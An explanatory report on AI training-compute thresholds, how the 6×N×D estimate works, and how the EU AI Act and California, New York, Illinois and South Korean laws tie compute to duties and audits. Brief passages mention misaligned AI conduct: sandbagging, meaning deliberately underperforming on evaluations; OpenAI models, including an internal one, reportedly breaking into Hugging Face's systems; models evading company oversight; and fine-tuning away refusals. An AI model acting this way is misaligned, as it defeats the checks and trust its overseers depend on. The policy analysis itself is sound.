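# Training compute thresholds and AI audits: what a FLOP count can trigger, where it fails, and how the two can be combined

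## Training compute, thresholds and audits explained

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have used compute thresholds, which are set amounts of training compute, to single out models for extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A developer whose model passes that threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across society.

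Audits are another way to oversee the same companies. An independent examiner gets access to non-public material and checks the company's claims, systems and practices against a standard. Applying a threshold takes little more than a multiplication, but a regulator learns very little about any particular model from the result. Audits can provide much more information, but they cost much more. The policy dispute is over how much to rely on each.

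### What the number counts

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions a little better. The computer does this by multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

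FLOP measure an amount of computation and are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Over a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A single chip would need roughly a thousand years at the same speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel for months.

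Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a pretrained model as having a rich grasp of language but not yet following instructions. All later training is called post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or reward it for good results (reinforcement learning), which also improves skills such as coding and reasoning.

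Post-training used to add very little to a model's total training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an educated guess of about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model on example answers, or 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built to reason at length, it puts post-training at about 20% of the compute budget. The AI Act's term, "cumulative compute", covers both pretraining and post-training.

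Inference compute is the number of operations a finished model uses each time it runs, and it adds nothing to the model's training total. A model that works through a problem for many pages before answering uses far more inference compute than one that answers at once, and often gives a better answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that reinforcement learning and inference compute have both grown in importance relative to pretraining.

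### Where the formula 6 × N × D comes from

Anyone who knows two facts about a planned model can estimate its training compute before training starts:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for each training token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count for the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

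Each token goes through a forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction. The computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter.

The computer then runs the backward pass, tracing the prediction error back through the model to find out how each parameter should change. For each parameter, it carries the error signal back to the previous layer (a multiplication and an addition) and works out the correction to the parameter itself (another multiplication and another addition). Each of these jobs is about as large as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per token and the total is 6. Erben and colleagues point out that a parameter the developer has frozen, so that it stays fixed while others change, takes only 4 operations per token because the computer can skip the correction.

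The formula leaves out the compute a transformer uses to relate each token to others in the same passage, which rises with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues omitted it because it was a small share of the total for the models they studied. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, keeps the factor of 6 and adds a term for passage length.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and N counts only the parameters used for each token. If a model stores 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for any one token, N is 40 billion. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts compute this way for the open models it compares. Two models with the same total number of parameters can therefore fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

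### A worked example

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published the figures, and few developers do. It has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and went through pretraining on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same number. Erben and colleagues compared it with a more detailed calculation that accounts for passage length, which gave 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher. The formula also works for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

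An error of 6% hardly matters for a model at 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the European line. It could matter a good deal for one at 9.7 × 10^24, which the short formula would put just under the line and the long one just over it. (Developers can also estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, and the two methods do not always agree.)

The table compares Llama 3.1 405B with four other models and two thresholds. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the US threshold, from a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force, was 10^26. The numbers for GPT-4 and Grok-3 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. The number for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, comes from *ÜberWeb*.

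| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Qwen3-8B's developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used, but the model has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Meta's, and its training compute is a sixth of the European threshold. Training compute depends on the product of model size and data, so a small model trained on a very large amount of text can stay well below the threshold.

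According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it takes about 17 months to rise tenfold, from the 10^25 threshold to the 10^26 one. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4's, at around 5 × 10^26. Most developers keep their numbers private, so there may well be larger runs.

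### Why people took compute as a sign of capability

Lawmakers are interested in training compute because it is linked to what models can do. The link comes from scaling laws, which are patterns that researchers found by measurement. As developers put more compute into training, a model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve, and one can extend the curve to guess how a larger model will perform.

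Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models, the smallest with a few hundred parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For each they recorded the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text (lower is better). When they divided compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, the loss followed a power law:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. This small improvement held steady across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The design of the model mattered much less. Changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. So someone who knew the compute but nothing about the design could still make a decent guess at the loss.

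Developers began using such curves to plan training. Meta trained small models on different data mixes to predict how a large one would perform, and used scaling laws to choose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model.

Heim and Koessler explain why a lower loss, though harmless in itself, can signal greater risk: lower loss tends to go with greater capability, many capabilities are useful to attackers as well as to everyone else, and people rely more heavily on capable models, so failures do more harm. Each of these links is weaker than the one before it. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy (an easily measured stand-in) for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Erben and colleagues add that compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any single task, whereas a regulator worried about biological weapons, for example, cares about the single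 task. The curves also assume a fixed way of training. Better methods get the same result from fewer operations, and the shift towards post-training and inference has further weakened the link between training compute and capability.

### A threshold is not a cap

Whether such a rough proxy is good enough depends on what happens to a developer who crosses the line. Under a compute threshold, the developer takes on extra duties. It may still train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and release it in Europe, as long as it meets the AI Act's requirements for models of that size. A cap would forbid the training run. If the European threshold had been a worldwide cap, Meta could not lawfully have trained Llama 3.1 405B.

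A mistake has different consequences under a threshold and under a cap. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, the developer pays for an assessment that finds little, whereas a cap would keep everyone from getting the model at all. One can therefore consistently accept compute as a trigger for an assessment and reject it as grounds for a ban.

Heim and Koessler make a similar distinction between duties. They want compute to be an initial filter that determines who must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. A compute filter still misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

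### Evaluations and audits

The tests in question are evaluations. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model a set of programs with known security flaws and count how many it manages to exploit. The result is a fact about one version of the model under one set of conditions, and the developer can produce it without any outsider in the room. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for measurements of companies as well as models.)

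Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For the most advanced AI, they add that the auditor must be independent of the developer and have deep, secure access to non-public information. This can include the model's inner workings, records of its training and interviews with staff.

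In the security test example, an auditor would want to know whether the company tested the same version it released and whether it left out bad results. The auditor would also check how well the company protects the model from theft and whether it already uses a stronger model internally that no customer has seen. Even a better evaluation of the released model would not reveal that stronger model. An audit usually includes evaluations, but running many evaluations on its own model does not mean a developer has been audited.

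Brundage and colleagues also treat verification as a separate task, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a training compute figure. The FLOP count that brings a model under the law generally starts as the developer's own statement, so even the simplest rule may need someone to check the records behind it.

A regulator with a reliable count of training compute knows roughly how large an effort went into a model, and can guess that the model is among the more capable ones. The count doesn't show how the model responds to a user who wants help with an attack, or whether the company would notice. Which legal questions can regulators settle from the count alone, and which require someone to examine the model and the company first?

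## Where current laws draw the line and what crossing it requires

Under the EU AI Act, a FLOP count alone can be enough to require a developer to report a model to the European Commission. It doesn't conclusively determine which models belong in the strictest category, because developers may dispute a model's inclusion and the Commission may add much smaller models. American states set the compute threshold ten times higher and also consider the company's revenue. Of the laws compared here, only Illinois's requires an outside audit.

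### How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk category

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can handle many different tasks, and puts some of them in a narrower class of models with systemic risk. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market under its own name is the model's provider and has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

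The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only a rule of thumb. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. GPT-3 and Qwen3-8B were both trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so on compute alone they would carry the basic duties but not the heavier ones.

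Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

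Article 51(2) provides a shortcut to the capability test by presuming that a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has high-impact capabilities. The Commission doesn't have to test anything first, and a provider that disagrees has to produce the evidence. The law doesn't presume that a model below the threshold lacks such capabilities.

Suppose a company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it matched the best models in the world. Under the wording of Article 51(1)(a), the model would be in the category, and the company would owe the same duties as a developer that used ten times the compute. But it might never have to notify anyone. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the duty to notify as covering only models that reach the compute threshold and large modifications of models already in the category, at least until the Commission adopts other benchmarks. It is therefore up to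 the Commission and its panel to find very capable models below the threshold.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It would do so through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission writes and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way.

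### Notifying the Commission and disputing the label

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Large training runs take a lot of planning, so the Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins. A company that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to report it within two weeks of making that estimate, perhaps months before there is a finished model to test. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep tracking its compute use, even after release, because any further training it does on the model adds to the total.

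The notification can be short. It has to give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at that figure.

Article 52(2) lets the provider argue, in the same notification, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof and must supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to include details of the model's design, data and training. Safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests don't qualify a model for the exception, because the Commission considers that they reduce the risk without removing it. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

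However, the Commission says that the level that counts as high-impact capabilities is not fixed, since the most advanced models keep improving, and that it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so its provider would have a decent argument that the model is no longer among the most advanced. Rebuttal could therefore partly make up for a fixed threshold becoming outdated, but only one model at a time, and the provider has to make the case.

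If the Commission accepts the argument, the heavier duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can put the model back in the category later.

### Designating a model that the threshold misses

When the Commission considers whether to designate a model, it has to look at the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Training compute is one of seven. The others are:

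- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- its capabilities, as shown by benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
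- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight these criteria, and having 10,000 business users establishes only that a model has high reach. The Commission still has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The category could therefore in principle include a mediocre model with an enormous audience or a very capable one with few users and modest compute.

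A provider that the Commission designates in this way takes on the heavier duties when it learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that passed the threshold if its provider failed to report it. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may also have to pay a fine. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

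### What the provider has to do

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harmful things.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development.
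- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

These come on top of the basic duties. Providers of free and open-source models are normally excused from some of the paperwork, but not if the model is in the systemic-risk category.

None of the four duties requires a company to hire an auditor. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the evaluations can be internal or external, so a company may test its own model and write up its own results. Outsiders become involved mainly through the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to how a provider can meet its duties. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks and gives the AI Office a report on each model.

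The code also commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none who qualified. In that second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

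After release, signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than the Act requires, but it falls short of an audit as Brundage and colleagues define one, because the evaluators examine the model and don't have to examine the company's records or check whether its claims are true.

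*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and that Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their measures with those in the code, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. It has also promised to take into account that the market for outside evaluators is still young and that their methods may be inconsistent.

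### When another company modifies the model

Companies often train existing models further, but the Act does not specify when doing so makes them providers in their own right. In its guidelines, the European Commission says this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, it treats a company as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

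Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning on example answers took about one thirty-sixth of that third. Even the much heavier post-training of DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below the one-third threshold if another company had done it. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

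If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. This fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^26 before becoming a provider, about fifty times as much as one who doesn't.

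If the original model is in the systemic-risk category and the modifier passes the one-third mark, the new model is presumed to be in it too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties. If the original model is outside the category, the modifier's documentation need only cover the modification.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This makes the rule fair between large and small models, but a fraction of compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Fine-tuning an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take very little compute. The one-third mark is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider on the ground that the systemic risk has changed significantly, but nobody would have notified it of the modification.

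### What the AI Office can enforce since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Christoph notes that the Office may appoint independent experts to do this and may request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

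Article 92 is the closest the Act comes to a compulsory outside examination. A provider must give the evaluators access and cannot choose them. But an evaluation happens only if the Commission decides on one, so a model can spend its whole life on the market without ever undergoing one.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a company with a turnover below €500 million the maximum is €15 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

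The European Commission plans to begin with technical dialogues with providers rather than fines. On its help site, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. The Commission has since started to use the mildest of those powers, requests for information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models.

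*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act a week before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It changed very little for the models at issue here, leaving in place the classification rules, the 10^25 threshold, the Annex XIII criteria, the Article 55 duties, the powers in Articles 91 to 93 and the fines. However, the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU, so the code stays voluntary, and the Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

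The regulation made larger changes to the AI Office's powers over AI systems, meaning products built on models. The office now supervises most systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, such as a large AI developer's chatbot. To enforce the rules for these systems, it may enter business premises in the EU, examine records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. An auditor would want these powers, but the regulation did not add them to Articles 91 to 93. An official checking how a company tested its model under Article 55 would therefore still have to rely on documents and access to the model.

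### Does the EU Act reach a model that never leaves the company?

An AI developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI stated in its technical report that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Whether the AI Act covers such a model is disputed.

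The argument against covering internal models starts from the Act's text. Article 2 applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, which means supplying them for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The law firm Weil concludes in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not apply to purely internal use, provided that the model is not essential for providing a product or service and its use does not affect the rights of individuals.

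Those conditions come from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, and they may be hard for an AI developer to meet. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot. The developer could argue that the model isn't essential to providing the chatbot because engineers could have written the code themselves, but this argument gets weaker as engineers write less of the code.

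The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that the exception for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. This follows the last part of recital 97, which says that such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in advanced AI, has set out four readings of the Act that would bring internal use within its scope. One relies on the term "putting into service", which for AI systems includes a company's own use in the EU. Critics can reply that Article 2 uses this term for systems and not for general-purpose models. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive because a developer that deploys a model internally will usually have built it into a system with tools and permissions, and recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its developer puts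 such a system into service. This reading still requires some use in the EU, so it might not cover a model that only employees in California can access.

The operative text supports the critics, since it would cover a model that a company never supplies to anyone only if read very broadly. The recital supports the Commission, but EU courts don't let recitals override the articles they help interpret, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

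The Commission's definition of a model narrows the dispute. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, and it treats everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. If a company releases one version and keeps a stronger version from the same run for its own researchers, the stronger version therefore counts as part of a model already on the market. The duty to notify can also arise before pretraining starts, and Article 55 covers risks from development. The remaining doubt concerns a model from a separate pretraining run that the company never releases in any form.

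### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 brought the compute threshold into American policy. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic. Companies had to tell the federal government about such training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft and what their adversarial tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order did not require an outside audit. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold.

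California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional obligations.

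Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

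A large developer also has to disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators in its risk assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that it involved none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53 is lighter than the European law but clearer about unreleased models, so it largely avoids the European argument over them. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks.

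New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The act does not require them to bring in an auditor. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for covered companies.

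Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, but is otherwise similar to California's law. It became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Until the audits begin, companies in all three states can meet their duties by running their own tests and publishing their own account of them.

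### South Korea, and the laws side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree also sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute, but the safety duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and can affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a large scale. A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. Fines under the act go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

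| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue test | Main duties above the line | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption; the Commission can also designate models below it | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | No, but the AI Office can order an evaluation, and the voluntary code provides for outside testing |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training runs, security measures and test results to the federal government | No |
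| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, assess internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | Over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, plus the audit | Yes, every year from 2028 |
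| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | None for the safety duties | Assess and reduce risks, handle incidents, report to the ministry | No |

For models above 10^26 FLOP, a developer's duties in California also depend on its revenue. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model the size of Grok-3 and sold it worldwide would have to meet all of the EU's systemic-risk duties. California would require a transparency report and prompt notice of incidents, but not a safety framework.

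## The case for training compute as a first filter

A FLOP count is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, yet all the laws compared so far start with one. Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, defended that choice most systematically.

Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator can't study every model closely, so it has to choose some before it knows which ones are dangerous. Using a number that is easy to measure lets developers know where they stand, while using something closer to the actual risk applies the rule to the right models but is usually harder to measure. Heim and Koessler would use a crude measurement only for duties that are fairly cheap and easy to lift, such as notifying a regulator, and require a better one for costly or lasting duties.

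Their argument for training compute as the crude measurement runs roughly as follows:

1. Among general-purpose models, more training compute tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk.
2. Developers can estimate the number before training starts.
3. Outsiders can check it without learning the company's secrets.
4. It rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares small developers.
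5. No other metric has all these properties at once.

They conclude that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They also argue that the amount of compute takes little effort to calculate and is hard to manipulate.

### How well the premises hold

Scaling laws link compute to capability. Heim and Koessler call this link the most important of compute's properties and perhaps the most controversial (the AI researcher Sara Hooker, for example, questions whether compute is a useful proxy for risk). They accept that scaling laws are patterns in past data and could stop holding, but in 2024 they expected any such change to be gradual.

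The claim about early estimates is stronger. Companies plan large runs in advance, so they can take precautions from the start of training. Before there is anything to test, for example, a company can protect its data centre against thieves who might copy the unfinished model. The claim is weaker for a model that a company keeps training indefinitely because, as Erben and colleagues point out, there is no single moment when the company commits to the run.

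Outside checks are possible because many developers rent their chips. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that Heim co-wrote, that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. An outsider with access to those records could work out a customer's total operations without seeing the model's design or data. The check is less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

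Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. Few university groups or start-ups can spend that much on one model. The estimate assumes a low rental price and leaves out staff and earlier experiments, so real projects cost far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

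However, a fixed threshold protects small developers less each year as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, the $7 million run would now cost a little over $3 million. In California, a State Assembly committee added a revenue test to SB 53 alongside the compute threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The committee set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million.

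Compute is hard to game only if methods stay the same. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model if it uses the same methods, but with better methods it can stay under without giving up capability. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. That is fair to the developer, but the regulator misses a capable model either way.

### The comparison with other metrics

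Heim and Koessler rate eleven metrics to show that only training compute has all these properties. The ratings are their own judgement, and they describe the result as a first pass. The table gives eight of the eleven. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer used 10^25 FLOP to get a result that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP with older methods, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

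| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Outsiders can check it | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
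| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

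Training compute gets the top rating in every column except risk, where four other metrics rate higher. So Heim and Koessler are claiming that the better signs of danger are too slow, too uncertain or too easy to manipulate for a first pass, not that compute is the best sign.

Capability evaluations are the obvious alternative. Heim and Koessler object that small changes in the wording of a question can produce large changes in the result, and that failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent. A company could also pick convenient tests or deliberately train its model to do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Effective compute would account for improvements in methods, but there is no agreement on which performance measure to use when comparing old and new methods. Heim and Koessler find effective compute highly promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

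Parameters are easy to count, but a mixture-of-experts design can add many of them without making the model more capable. The number of users is little help in judging a model stolen before its release. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but experts have very little history to base them on.

Heim and Koessler describe capability evaluation as very challenging but rate its ease of measurement as medium. One could dispute this and some of their other ratings, but the outcome wouldn't change much, because it depends mostly on the timing column. Loss tracks risk better than compute does, is nearly as easy to measure and is just as hard to circumvent, but nobody knows it until the model exists. Someone who thinks a regulator can wait until training is over therefore has much less reason to accept their conclusion.

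### What the filter should leave undecided

Heim and Koessler's two-step approach, which uses compute to select models and test results to determine safeguards, has precedents in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although crossing that threshold doesn't itself make a platform harmful.

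They would also keep compute out of most AI law. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, so the rules should apply to that use. A small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. Liability and criminal law should apply whatever the FLOP count. They are more willing to let compute determine what a company must do when the threshold is so high that only a handful of rich companies would cross it.

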